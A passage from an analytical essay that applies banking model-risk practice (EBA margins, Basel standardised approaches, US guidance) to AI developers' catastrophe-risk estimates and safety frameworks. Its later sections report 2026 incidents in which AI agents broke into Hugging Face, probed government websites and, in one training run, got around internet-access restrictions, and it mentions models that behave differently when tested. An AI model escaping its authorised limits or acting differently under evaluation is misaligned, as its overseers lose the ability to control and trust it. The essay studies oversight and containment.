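If the bank had only 1,000 records, C would rise from 0.19 to 0.59 percentage points. Adding the margins is itself cautious, because it assumes all the errors point the same way. If the three errors were independent, the usual formula would give a total of 0.26 points instead of 0.44.

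The EBA expects a bank that adds a margin to plan how to remove each underlying weakness within a reasonable time, so that the margins for A and B shrink and eventually disappear. It also warns banks against adjustments so large that they distort the estimate.

In a discussion paper on simplifying these rules, the EBA (2026) acknowledged that the work on A and B is sometimes out of proportion to the uncertainty involved. It also found that banks calculate C in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, and that some methods are too conservative for portfolios with few defaults. It proposed an optional shortcut for A and B and a more standard method for C. The consultation closed on May 10, 2026, and Capco's *EU Banking Supervision Simplification part 2* (2026) notes that the proposals are not final policy.

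The invented claim has the same difficulty as low-default portfolios, but in an extreme form. If the developer based the margin C on the 30 developer-years without a catastrophe, which support only an upper bound of 9.5%, the margin would be 94 times the estimate. Any developer with the same record would get the same margin, however good or bad its safeguards. The developer therefore has to base C on something else, such as the spread of its experts' answers.

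The EBA's sequence of correcting an estimate before adding a margin is more useful here than its statistics. If experts think that the AI model's help raises each of the three figures from 0.1 to 0.2, the developer must first correct the estimate from 0.001 to 0.008. It should not present this increase as a margin for caution, because the margin is meant for unknown errors and this one is known. Category A would then cover problems such as the lack of a reliable count of serious attempts, and category B would cover a more capable AI model that the developer has already decided to release next quarter.

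### Stacking four uncertain factors

Suppose the developer has made its corrections and still gets 0.001. Its experts are unsure about the number of attempts and the probabilities of the three steps it puts at 0.1 each. Their uncertainty about each of these four factors follows a lognormal distribution with its median at the developer's figure and its 95th percentile 3.16 times higher. They therefore see a 1-in-20 chance of more than 6.3 attempts a year, and the same chance that the third step succeeds more than 32% of the time. The first step stays at 0.5.

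Multiplying factors adds their logarithms. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln(3.16)/1.645, or 0.70. If the four factors are independent, the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of √4 × 0.70 = 1.40, and the 95th percentile of the product is e^(1.645 × 1.40) = 10 times the median. The cautious figure is then 0.01. If the factors always rise and fall together, the standard deviations add up to 2.80, and the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, or 0.1.

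| Correlation between the logarithms of any two factors | 95th percentile of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A common shortcut is to set every factor at its own 95th percentile and multiply them. This gives 0.1, which is the 95th percentile of the product only if the factors move together perfectly. If they are independent, the true risk has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of exceeding 0.1, so calling 0.1 the 95th percentile greatly exaggerates the uncertainty.

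Independence is the less plausible of the two extremes. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independence but that their builders can rarely justify it, since an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. The number of attempts is probably correlated with the steps too, because more people will try an attack that has become easier. The developer should therefore expect a figure between 0.01 and 0.1, but would struggle to say where in that range. Four factors have six pairwise correlations to estimate and ten factors have 45, and errors in these estimates can cancel out the benefit of including the correlations.

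The spread also affects the best estimate, because a few very high values pull the average of a lognormal curve above its median. With four independent factors, the average risk is about 0.0027 a year, nearly three times the developer's figure. If the factors move together, it is about 0.05 a year. A developer that published the median as its expected number of catastrophes would therefore understate that number even before considering a margin.

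Whether to publish the average or the 95th percentile depends on the decision the estimate will inform. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require upper-bound estimates, whereas choosing between safeguards may need only a rough ranking. Using 95th percentiles can distort that ranking, because they raise the estimates most for the factors that experts know least about. A developer that compared safeguards this way might spend its effort on the least understood risks instead of the largest ones.

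### When a cautious figure is not cautious

In 2011, US banking agencies accepted that banks could handle uncertainty by making their risk models deliberately pessimistic. But they gave several warnings, including that an extreme point on a distribution may not be conservative if the distribution itself is wrong. The FDIC repeated these warnings in its version of the guidance.

The figure of 0.01 for the invented claim is such a point. It depends on the experts' ranges, which are probably too narrow. If the 95th percentile of each factor should have been 10 times the median instead of 3.16 times, the chance that the true risk exceeds 0.01 is about 20%, not the 5% the developer reports. Moving to the 99th percentile of the same curve would help less than the developer expected, because the curve is too narrow.

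The agencies also warned that an assumption that starts out conservative may not stay that way. For AI, it could stop being conservative within months. If the hazard rate doubled every year, a tenfold margin would last 3.3 years. If it doubled every four months, a tenfold margin would last 13 months and a 3.16-fold margin less than seven. A developer that publishes a cautious figure should therefore also publish the growth rate it assumed and the date when the margin would run out.

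In a complex risk model, it may also be hard to tell which way to adjust an estimate to be cautious. Suppose attackers can choose between two routes, and the developer deliberately overstates how well one of them works. This raises the developer's estimate of the total risk, which looks cautious, but the developer may then concentrate its safeguards on that route and neglect the other.

A bank that regards a cautious adjustment as the solution may also stop trying to improve the risk model. If the adjustments are excessive, users may learn to discount the results. For example, a manager who knows that the validators multiply every estimate by 100 can divide by 100 to undo the adjustment.

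The agencies responded by requiring banks to prove that their estimates were conservative. A bank had to define "conservative", measure how conservative its estimates were and explain this to the people who used them. It could use sensitivity analysis as part of the proof. An AI developer could meet this standard by stating that 0.01 is the 95th percentile of a particular panel's estimates on a particular date, assuming the four factors are independent. A validator can dispute every part of that statement, but has nothing to check if the developer only calls its estimate "conservative".

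The 2026 guidance that replaced the 2011 text contains none of these warnings. In it, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say only that a bank may need "overlays" or adjustments when a risk model stops performing as expected, and that analysis of a purchased model can support such changes. US banks therefore have no official advice on how a margin can mislead, although the older warnings still hold.

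### Safety margins in AI frameworks

A developer that judges only whether its AI model has crossed a capability threshold has no probability estimate to add a margin to. Instead, it adds a margin by strengthening safeguards before the model reaches the threshold.

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their AI model has not reached, according to the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires a safety margin when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. METR's (2025) outline for safety frameworks, which is based on the Code, also lists "appropriate safety margins"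 next to scientific standards for testing.

These allowances resemble the EBA's categories. Undetected capabilities are a flaw in the method, as in category A, and later improvements are a change in conditions, as in category B. But a European bank has to quantify each weakness and add the result to its estimate, while under the Code the margin need only be appropriate, so two developers could sign it, apply very different margins and both claim to comply.

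Some early company policies contained numbers based on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better training methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computing, the developer counts each unit of computing twice. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger an alarm in its tests and the level it considered dangerous. A model just below the alarm level could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

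In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of later improvements, and it designed its warning tests to leave an adequate buffer. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework required tests at every doubling. These intervals were easy to check, but relying on them meant assuming that danger grows smoothly with effective compute. Collman, Rogero and Brewer objected in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that OpenAI could not know whether a smaller increase, such as 1.5 times, might cross a dangerous threshold between tests.

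Later versions relied more on judgement. By March 2025, Anthropic's policy called for a report arguing that a threshold was "sufficiently far away", and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again. In February 2025, DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models "regularly", with an alert for when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. Judgement can account for sudden jumps that a fixed multiple would miss. But without a definition of distance, an outsider can't check whether "sufficiently far away" is far enough, as they could check whether Anthropic had tested at four times the computing.

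### Treating an AI model as dangerous in case it is

A developer can also allow for uncertainty by treating its AI model as though it had crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology and chemistry, the level its policy uses for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. It did so although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

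In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI classified it as Critical on September 1.

Precautionary classification keeps stricter safeguards on an AI model until tests show that it is safe. A weak test therefore leaves the safeguards in place, whereas it would make the model look safer under a rule that requires proof of danger. This gives developers a reason to improve their tests, which an ordinary margin does not always do.

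The phrase "cannot rule out" has no set probability attached, though. Suppose that before testing, the invented developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its AI model has a dangerous capability, and that its test would detect the capability 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. Developers might disagree about whether that is low enough to rule the capability out.

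In the invented claim, if the capability raised the probabilities of the second and third steps from 0.1 to 0.4 each, the yearly risk with it would be 0.016. A 4% chance that the capability is present despite the clean test would then bring the overall yearly risk to about 0.0016, 60% above the published figure.

Developers could find out how wide their margins are by recording every precautionary classification and what later evidence showed. If nearly all the classifications proved correct within weeks, as with Astra, the developer would be acting only just in time. If hardly any did, the margin would be wide and some of the restrictions probably unnecessary. A few cases are not enough to estimate the share that prove correct, but cases would accumulate much faster than catastrophes because new AI models are released more often.

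### What silence about unknown risks implies

Precautionary classification applies only to capabilities that a developer is already looking for. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, reviewed the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. Their main criticism concerns dangers that the developers are not looking for.

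Collman and colleagues argue that a framework protects against the routes to catastrophe that its developer has identified, which are neither a complete list nor a representative sample. Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. A developer that goes ahead anyway is therefore assuming that the risks it missed are small. None of the five developers estimated those risks or explained how it would do so, and none stated how much remaining risk it would accept. Collman and colleagues say developers have a strong incentive not to make an honest estimate, because the result might persuade investors and policymakers that the developers should stop.

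Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic wrote in its policy that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous, but that the capability was not understood well enough to include in its commitments. Anthropic also promised to show that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues replied that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it small. They added that Anthropic had promised to consider each omitted threat, but not all of them together. A hundred omitted threats, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, would together have a yearly chance of about 1 in 100.

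They want developers to publish their estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how often their tests miss dangers, and the highest remaining risk at which they would still go ahead. For the unknown part, they say, even a guess of "a 5% chance" would be useful, because 20%, 2% and 0.2% would call for very different decisions.

A developer could reply that no evidence would support such a number. A figure of 5% for dangers that nobody has imagined might just as well be 0.5% or 50%, and publishing it could make a guess look like a measurement. A developer that acts cautiously when unsure, as OpenAI did with Astra, may protect people better than one that publishes a precise but unsupported probability. Since the review, OpenAI has also replaced its 2023 framework, and the EU Code now requires a margin that allows for missed capabilities.

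This reply is right about the quality of the number but does not answer the point about omission. A developer that releases an AI model accepts whatever risk the unlisted dangers carry, and so takes a position on them. Publishing a rough figure would let others see that position and dispute it. The gaps have also persisted. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed persuasion or manipulation as a threat they covered.

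Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI. Their argument about omitted risks does not depend on this belief, so someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept the argument too.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg supplied a way to include such a guess in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument that produced it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

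P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance that it is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the published probability can no longer be used to judge how likely the catastrophe is, but the catastrophe will not necessarily happen.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the invented claim is seriously wrong, and that the yearly risk would be 5% in that case. The overall risk is

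0.001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

or about 0.0035, three and a half times the published figure. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the developer improved its safeguards until its own calculation gave 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would fall by only a quarter, to about 0.0026. Past a certain point, the developer would gain more from having independent people check its argument than from making its estimate smaller.

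| Chance that the argument is flawed | Yearly risk if it is | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.0011 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0015 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0035 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.011 |

This calculation covers errors that a percentile misses. The 95th percentile of 0.01 assumes that the four steps describe how a catastrophe would happen and that only the numbers are in doubt. Collman and colleagues give the example of older bridges, which often have extra supports because their designers could not calculate loads accurately. The supports allow for errors in the load, but a bridge can still fail for a reason its designers never considered, such as wind making it oscillate.

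Both inputs are hard to estimate. For the chance of a flaw, a validator could look at how often outside reviewers have found serious mistakes in similar risk estimates. If reviewers found that mistakes had made 2 of 40 estimates at least ten times too low, the rate would be 5%, not counting mistakes they missed. The developer's own record of three years without a catastrophe would lower the chance of a flaw only from 5% to about 4.3%, because that record would still be likely if the estimate were flawed and the true risk were 5% a year.

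The validator needs a cruder estimate of the risk if the argument fails, made without the developer's reasoning, such as a forecast from an outside panel. If that panel relied on the developer's published analysis, one mistake could affect both parts of the formula. The validator should also check for double counting, which the EBA mentions as a problem when banks quantify margins in many separate parts. If the developer's experts had already widened their ranges because they distrusted the four steps, adding 0.0025 would count some of that distrust twice.

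### Scenarios missing from the risk model

An analysis can describe every scenario it contains correctly and still underestimate the total risk. Participants at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because analysts can model only a small selection of the ways harm might occur. Such estimates can still help to compare safeguards or identify the main routes to harm, but they are poorly suited to showing that an AI model is safe, which is how the invented developer uses its estimate of 1 in 1,000.

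Omitting a scenario can only lower an estimate of the total risk, but the estimates for the included scenarios may be too high or too low. If an analyst overestimates the main scenario, the total could be too high even with several other scenarios missing. To call its estimate cautious for this reason, a developer would have to show that the overestimate was larger than the omitted risk, and it has no reliable way to measure either.

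Nobody has an objective test of when a list of scenarios is long enough. Jackson and colleagues note that coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have standard catalogues of attacks, and that full coverage is harder still for loss of control, which has no historical cases. The invented claim leaves out an AI model that escapes its developer's control, and attackers who find a route with fewer steps.

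A developer could roughly measure its coverage by saving its list of scenarios at the start of each year. At the end of the year, a validator would count how many serious near misses had followed a route on the list. If 14 out of 20 had, the list covered 70% of them. Dividing an estimate of 0.001 by 0.7 would raise it to about 0.0014.

That correction is probably too small. Near misses on unlisted routes are harder to notice, so the true coverage is likely to be below 70%. Near misses may also be a poor guide to which routes can lead to the worst outcomes. Attackers can also look for routes the developer overlooked. Collman and colleagues point out that a defender who covers 99% of the possible routes may stop only 1% of attacks by an opponent who is very good at exploiting gaps. If unlisted routes are also the least defended, capable attackers will move towards them, and the list will cover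 less than 70% of next year's risk.

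## What banks and AI developers do with the estimate

A margin added to an estimate protects people only if the higher estimate changes what somebody does. In a bank this happens almost automatically, because supervisors require more capital when the estimate rises. An AI developer that raises its estimate of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 has no such rule to follow.

### What capital does, and where it stops working

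Banks build up a capital buffer in good years and draw on it in bad ones, according to the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017). If a bank's risk model understates a loss, the buffer shrinks, and the bank can rebuild it by raising money from shareholders or lending less. If the loss exceeds the buffer, the bank fails and other institutions step in. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC took it over, protected its depositors and sold its deposits and loans to another bank within three weeks. A fund that banks pay into covered the cost.

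Capital requirements also make risky lending expensive. The invented bank that lent $10 billion needed about $586 million of capital. If its shareholders expect to earn 10% a year, that capital costs about $59 million a year, or roughly 0.6% of the amount lent. The bank therefore has a reason to avoid risky borrowers even in years when nobody defaults. It also has a reason to understate the risk, so supervisors check its risk model.

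Some of this could work for AI. A developer or its insurer could set aside $1 billion to cover a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, a fair premium would be about $1 million. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the premium would be ten times too low, but the victims would still be paid. This doesn't work when the loss is larger than anyone can cover. It can also fail when many policyholders have losses at once, as they might if ten developers shared a flaw, because an insurer expects few claims in any one year and keeps much less money than the sum of its policies. Payments also can't make up for deaths, though they may help the families.

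After a terminal loss, nobody would be left to make or receive payments. Even a loss that many people survived could be too widespread for a rescue, because the authorities would rely on the same power, communications and supply chains that had failed. Winding up a bank depends on healthy banks taking over its customers, and a society-wide loss would leave nothing comparable to them.

All the protection therefore has to come before the event. The developer can use its estimate to decide whether to train an AI model, whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. Training may also be dangerous if the AI model can reach outside systems, so an estimate made just before release may come too late.

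### When supervisors gave up on banks' own models

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approaches, which let banks use their own risk models for operational losses. According to its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), a review had found the approach inherently complex, and banks' models differed so much that nobody could compare the results, which had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. The Committee adopted the change in December 2017 as part of a wider effort to restore the credibility of banks' risk calculations. *Basel III* (2017) describes this effort as constraining the use of internal models.

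The Committee objected to the disagreement between banks' estimates, which a supervisor can see immediately. It did not claim that any bank's thousand-year loss was wrong, which would have been almost impossible to show. Comparing estimates would also work for AI developers. If ten of them published estimates for about equally dangerous AI models, and the highest was a hundred times the lowest, at least one estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true risk was.

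The replacement is a formula that every bank applies in the same way. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a bank starts with a business indicator, which measures its size from items in its accounts such as interest, fees and trading results. It multiplies the first €1 billion of this indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The sum is the business indicator component, BIC. The bank then multiplies by a factor that reflects its own losses:

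capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. When LC equals BIC, the factor is 1.

A bank with an indicator of €5 billion has a BIC of €720 million. If it has lost €48 million a year on average, LC is also €720 million, and so is the capital requirement. Doubling the losses raises the requirement by only 24%, to about €894 million. Ten years without any losses would cut it by 46%, to about €390 million, so the bank would still have to hold capital against losses it has never suffered.

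Few people fully defended the old models. The Clearing House (2016) and other American industry associations supported withdrawing them, but asked for a formula that responded better to each bank's risks, and for the evidence behind its calibration. Others objected to the withdrawal itself. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, written by practitioners in *risk.net*, called it a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence did not support. According to *Adios AMA*, banks worried that they would have less reason to invest in modelling operational risk. The new formula can also require more capital when banks merge. Before any adjustment for losses, two banks with indicators of €1 billion each need €240 million between them. If they merge, the combined bank needs €270 million, although its risks may be better spread.

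Countries may ignore loss history by fixing the factor at 1, and several have. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* gives these details:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Does loss history affect capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
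| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |

The reasons the British regulator, the PRA, had for leaving out loss history apply more strongly to AI than to banks. According to ORX, the PRA thought that rare, very large losses differ too much from one another to predict future ones, and that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes.

The United States had not adopted the formula by early 2026. On March 19, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a single set of standardised calculations for the largest banks (Orrick, 2026). The proposal would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. According to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, FDIC chair Travis Hill doubted that regulators could measure operational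 risk accurately with a complex standard formula either, and asked for comments on a simpler approach.

*Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* describes banks adapting their models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which supervisors look at each bank's particular risks and can ask for capital above the minimum. So banks still use the estimates to understand their risks, but the minimum requirement no longer depends on them.

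AI regulators already use training compute in a similar way. Like a bank's business indicator, it is easy to measure and only loosely related to risk. But a bank still holds some capital even if the formula misjudges its risk, whereas regulators use compute only to identify which AI models need a closer look.

### Too few prices to model

The Basel Committee let banks keep their own risk models for trading but removed the parts that had too little data. A trading desk's model contains hundreds of risk factors, such as exchange rates and the extra interest that a particular company pays on its bonds. Some can be observed in daily trades, but others show up in trades so rarely that a bank has almost no data for estimating how far they might move.

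To stay in the risk model, a factor has to pass a data test. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank must meet one of two conditions, counting at most one price a day:

- at least 24 real prices a year, with no 90-day period in the past 12 months containing fewer than four;
- at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months.

A real price comes from an actual transaction or from a quote at which somebody was committed to trade. Even an expert's valuation does not count. The 90-day condition stops a bank from relying on a burst of trading that ended months ago. Banks may count prices from an outside vendor only if the vendor submits to an audit, and a supervisor who finds the audit unsatisfactory can bar the vendor's data.

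If a factor fails the test, the bank must remove it from the risk model and calculate a separate charge for it from a stress scenario. The scenario must be at least as prudent as the risk model, which measures the other factors by the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes during a period of stress. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires it to assume the maximum possible loss.

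A validator could apply a similar test to the invented claim, which assumes 2 serious attempts a year and step probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Recorded attempts and controlled trials would count as real prices, but expert opinions would not. The developer can probably collect hundreds of observations of the first step by paying testers to get past its access controls. Uplift trials might supply enough observations of the second. The developer has no observations of the third and fourth steps, so it would have to drop its own figures for them.

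If the validator accepted the upper ends of the ranges in the earlier sensitivity analysis, 0.3 and 0.5, as a stress scenario, the yearly risk would be

2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

If the validator accepted no scenario, both steps would have to be given a probability of 1, and the yearly risk would be 0.1. The developer could fairly object that both steps are unlikely to be at their worst together, and the Committee allows some diversification between factors that fail its test. Still, 0.015 is a better starting point than 0.001 because it does not depend on two figures that nobody has observed.

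It is practical for a bank to assume the maximum possible loss because that loss is usually finite. A bank that owns a bond can lose no more than the bond is worth. The maximum loss from an AI model could be human extinction, and a rule that assumed this loss would prohibit any system whose developer could not rule it out. Some people would accept that result, but others would say that almost nothing can be ruled out completely, so the rule would prohibit harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

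Capability thresholds in AI frameworks resemble the data test, because both replace a doubtful probability with something observable. But a bank with too few prices automatically faces the stricter treatment, while a developer with too few good tests may see no sign of danger and so treat its model as below the threshold, unless it applies precautionary classification. An AI framework could copy the bank rule by requiring a minimum number of recent observations of the current AI model before the developer may use its own figure for a step. Results from the previous model should count only if the developer can show that they are still representative.

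### A limit on risk or a limit on capability

A developer that sets a capability threshold has some view of how much risk is acceptable, even if it has never written that view down. A risk threshold makes that view explicit, for example as the highest acceptable yearly probability of an event of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two kinds of threshold.

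Such limits are common elsewhere. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk lies between two such limits must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

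In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested a limit for accidents close in size to the SB 53 threshold. It would treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the probability were more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The invented claim of 1 in 1,000 is five times that limit. The comparison is rough because the statute also counts serious injuries and property damage, but a developer that published the claim as reassurance would have to explain why its activity deserves a looser limit than a chemical plant.

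Whoever sets a limit also has to specify what it covers. If ten developers each accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 100. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Industries also disagree on the right level. Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

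They saw several advantages in risk thresholds. Developers could compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and avoid spending most of their effort on the smaller one. Developers would also have to decide what risk is acceptable before seeing the estimate, which makes it harder to justify whatever figure comes out afterwards. Regulators could set a limit without prescribing safeguards that might soon be out of date.

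The main objection to a limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. A limit also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggested asking a different assessor about each step of an attack, so that no assessor can steer the total. This would help, but it would also make it harder to notice correlations between the steps.

Koessler and colleagues concluded that developers should set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To apply this to the invented claim, suppose that the developer will accept a yearly risk of at most 1 in 500, and that a more capable AI model would multiply the probabilities of the second and third steps by the same factor, k. The risk would be 0.001 × k², which reaches the limit when k is about 1.4. The capability threshold is therefore the test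 score at which experts think attackers would succeed at each of these steps about 14% of the time instead of 10%.

A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Any error in the risk model also carries over into the threshold. If the fourth step should have been 0.3, the risk already exceeds the limit at today's capability, and the threshold should have triggered months ago. Someone looking only at the test score could not tell.

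Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that developers' thresholds were still mostly qualitative or based on capabilities alone. They noted that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons address the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. One proposal they reviewed uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on its causes. If the combined probability of serious harm crossed a set limit, the developer would have to pause deployment or undergo an audit. The network can be updated as new test results arrive, and it does not assume that the steps leading to harm are independent.

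In a Bayesian network, the number of probabilities that experts must supply for an event grows exponentially with the number of its causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues described the view of Touzet and colleagues that some outcomes are so bad that developers should provide guarantees against them, and use probabilities for the rest. However, nobody knows how to give such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI model.

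The limit can still be useful if it is used only to stop releases. An estimate above it should stop a release, because evidence that a risk is too high is often good, but an estimate below it should not be enough to permit one, because such estimates leave out scenarios.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. The new policy relies on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

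The argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may take the lead, leaving the total risk no lower. Koessler and colleagues had warned two years earlier that if each developer measures only what it adds to the risk its competitors would create anyway, all of them can behave recklessly and blame one another. By contrast, a rival's shortage of capital does not lower a bank's own capital requirement.

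OpenAI, by contrast, restricted its most capable AI models several times during the summer and autumn. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on training meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but gave the model's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

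Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after incidents involving its own agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during a training run and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new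 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI has since published documentation for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

These measures resemble the compensating controls that the 2011 guidance asked for when a bank cannot validate a risk model. Limiting full access to a few testers is a restriction on use, and holding back a training run gives time to gather evidence. But a bank restricts its use of the risk model and may carry on with the business, whereas OpenAI restricted the AI model itself, which makes sense when there is no capital to absorb a mistake.

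The guidance also expected a bank to be open about what it could not validate. OpenAI disclosed much about its incidents, but it published no probability of catastrophe before or after any of these restrictions. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot judge from that condition whether the pause was too short or too long.

A developer could instead work out how strict a restriction needs to be. In the invented claim, the stress scenario for the two unobserved steps raised the yearly risk to 0.015. To bring it back to 0.001 through access controls alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of passing the first step from 1 in 2 to 1 in 30. It could test this. If 90 independent attempts by skilled testers all failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success would be about 1 in 30. Collecting 90 attempts takes weeks,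 whereas ten developers would need centuries to support the original claim with clean years alone. The result would not cover attackers more skilled than the testers or anyone who stole the weights.

Limiting access after release also does not prevent an AI model from escaping its limits during training, as OpenAI's agent did in September. OpenAI has called for developers to make a safety case before each frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases as a complement to risk models, which can supply the probabilities and causal routes that the argument needs. Before training, nobody can test the new AI model, so all the observations come from its predecessors. If the new model is much more capable, those observations may all be unrepresentative. A validator should therefore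 expect such a safety case to rest mostly on containment, meaning limits on what the AI model could reach if it misbehaved, since engineers can test those before training.

### Who may check the estimate

The 2011 standard of effective challenge requires a bank's models to be checked by people with the right incentives, competence and influence. Bank employees often do this checking, but if a trading desk's risk model fails its tests, the bank's supervisor can withdraw permission to use it for setting capital. No official currently has similar power over an AI developer's use of its own estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

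Outside evaluators have depended on the developers they check, as METR did when OpenAI had the right to review its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Evaluators inside a company can see training and monitoring records that visitors cannot, which would help them assess AI models that behave differently when tested. But they may become reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day. Bank supervisors have the same problem with the examiners they station inside large banks, but the bank's management does not pay those examiners' salaries.

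On September 29 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The board committee is useful because it gives the auditor someone to report to above the managers who want to release a product. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could ignore them and suffer only embarrassment.

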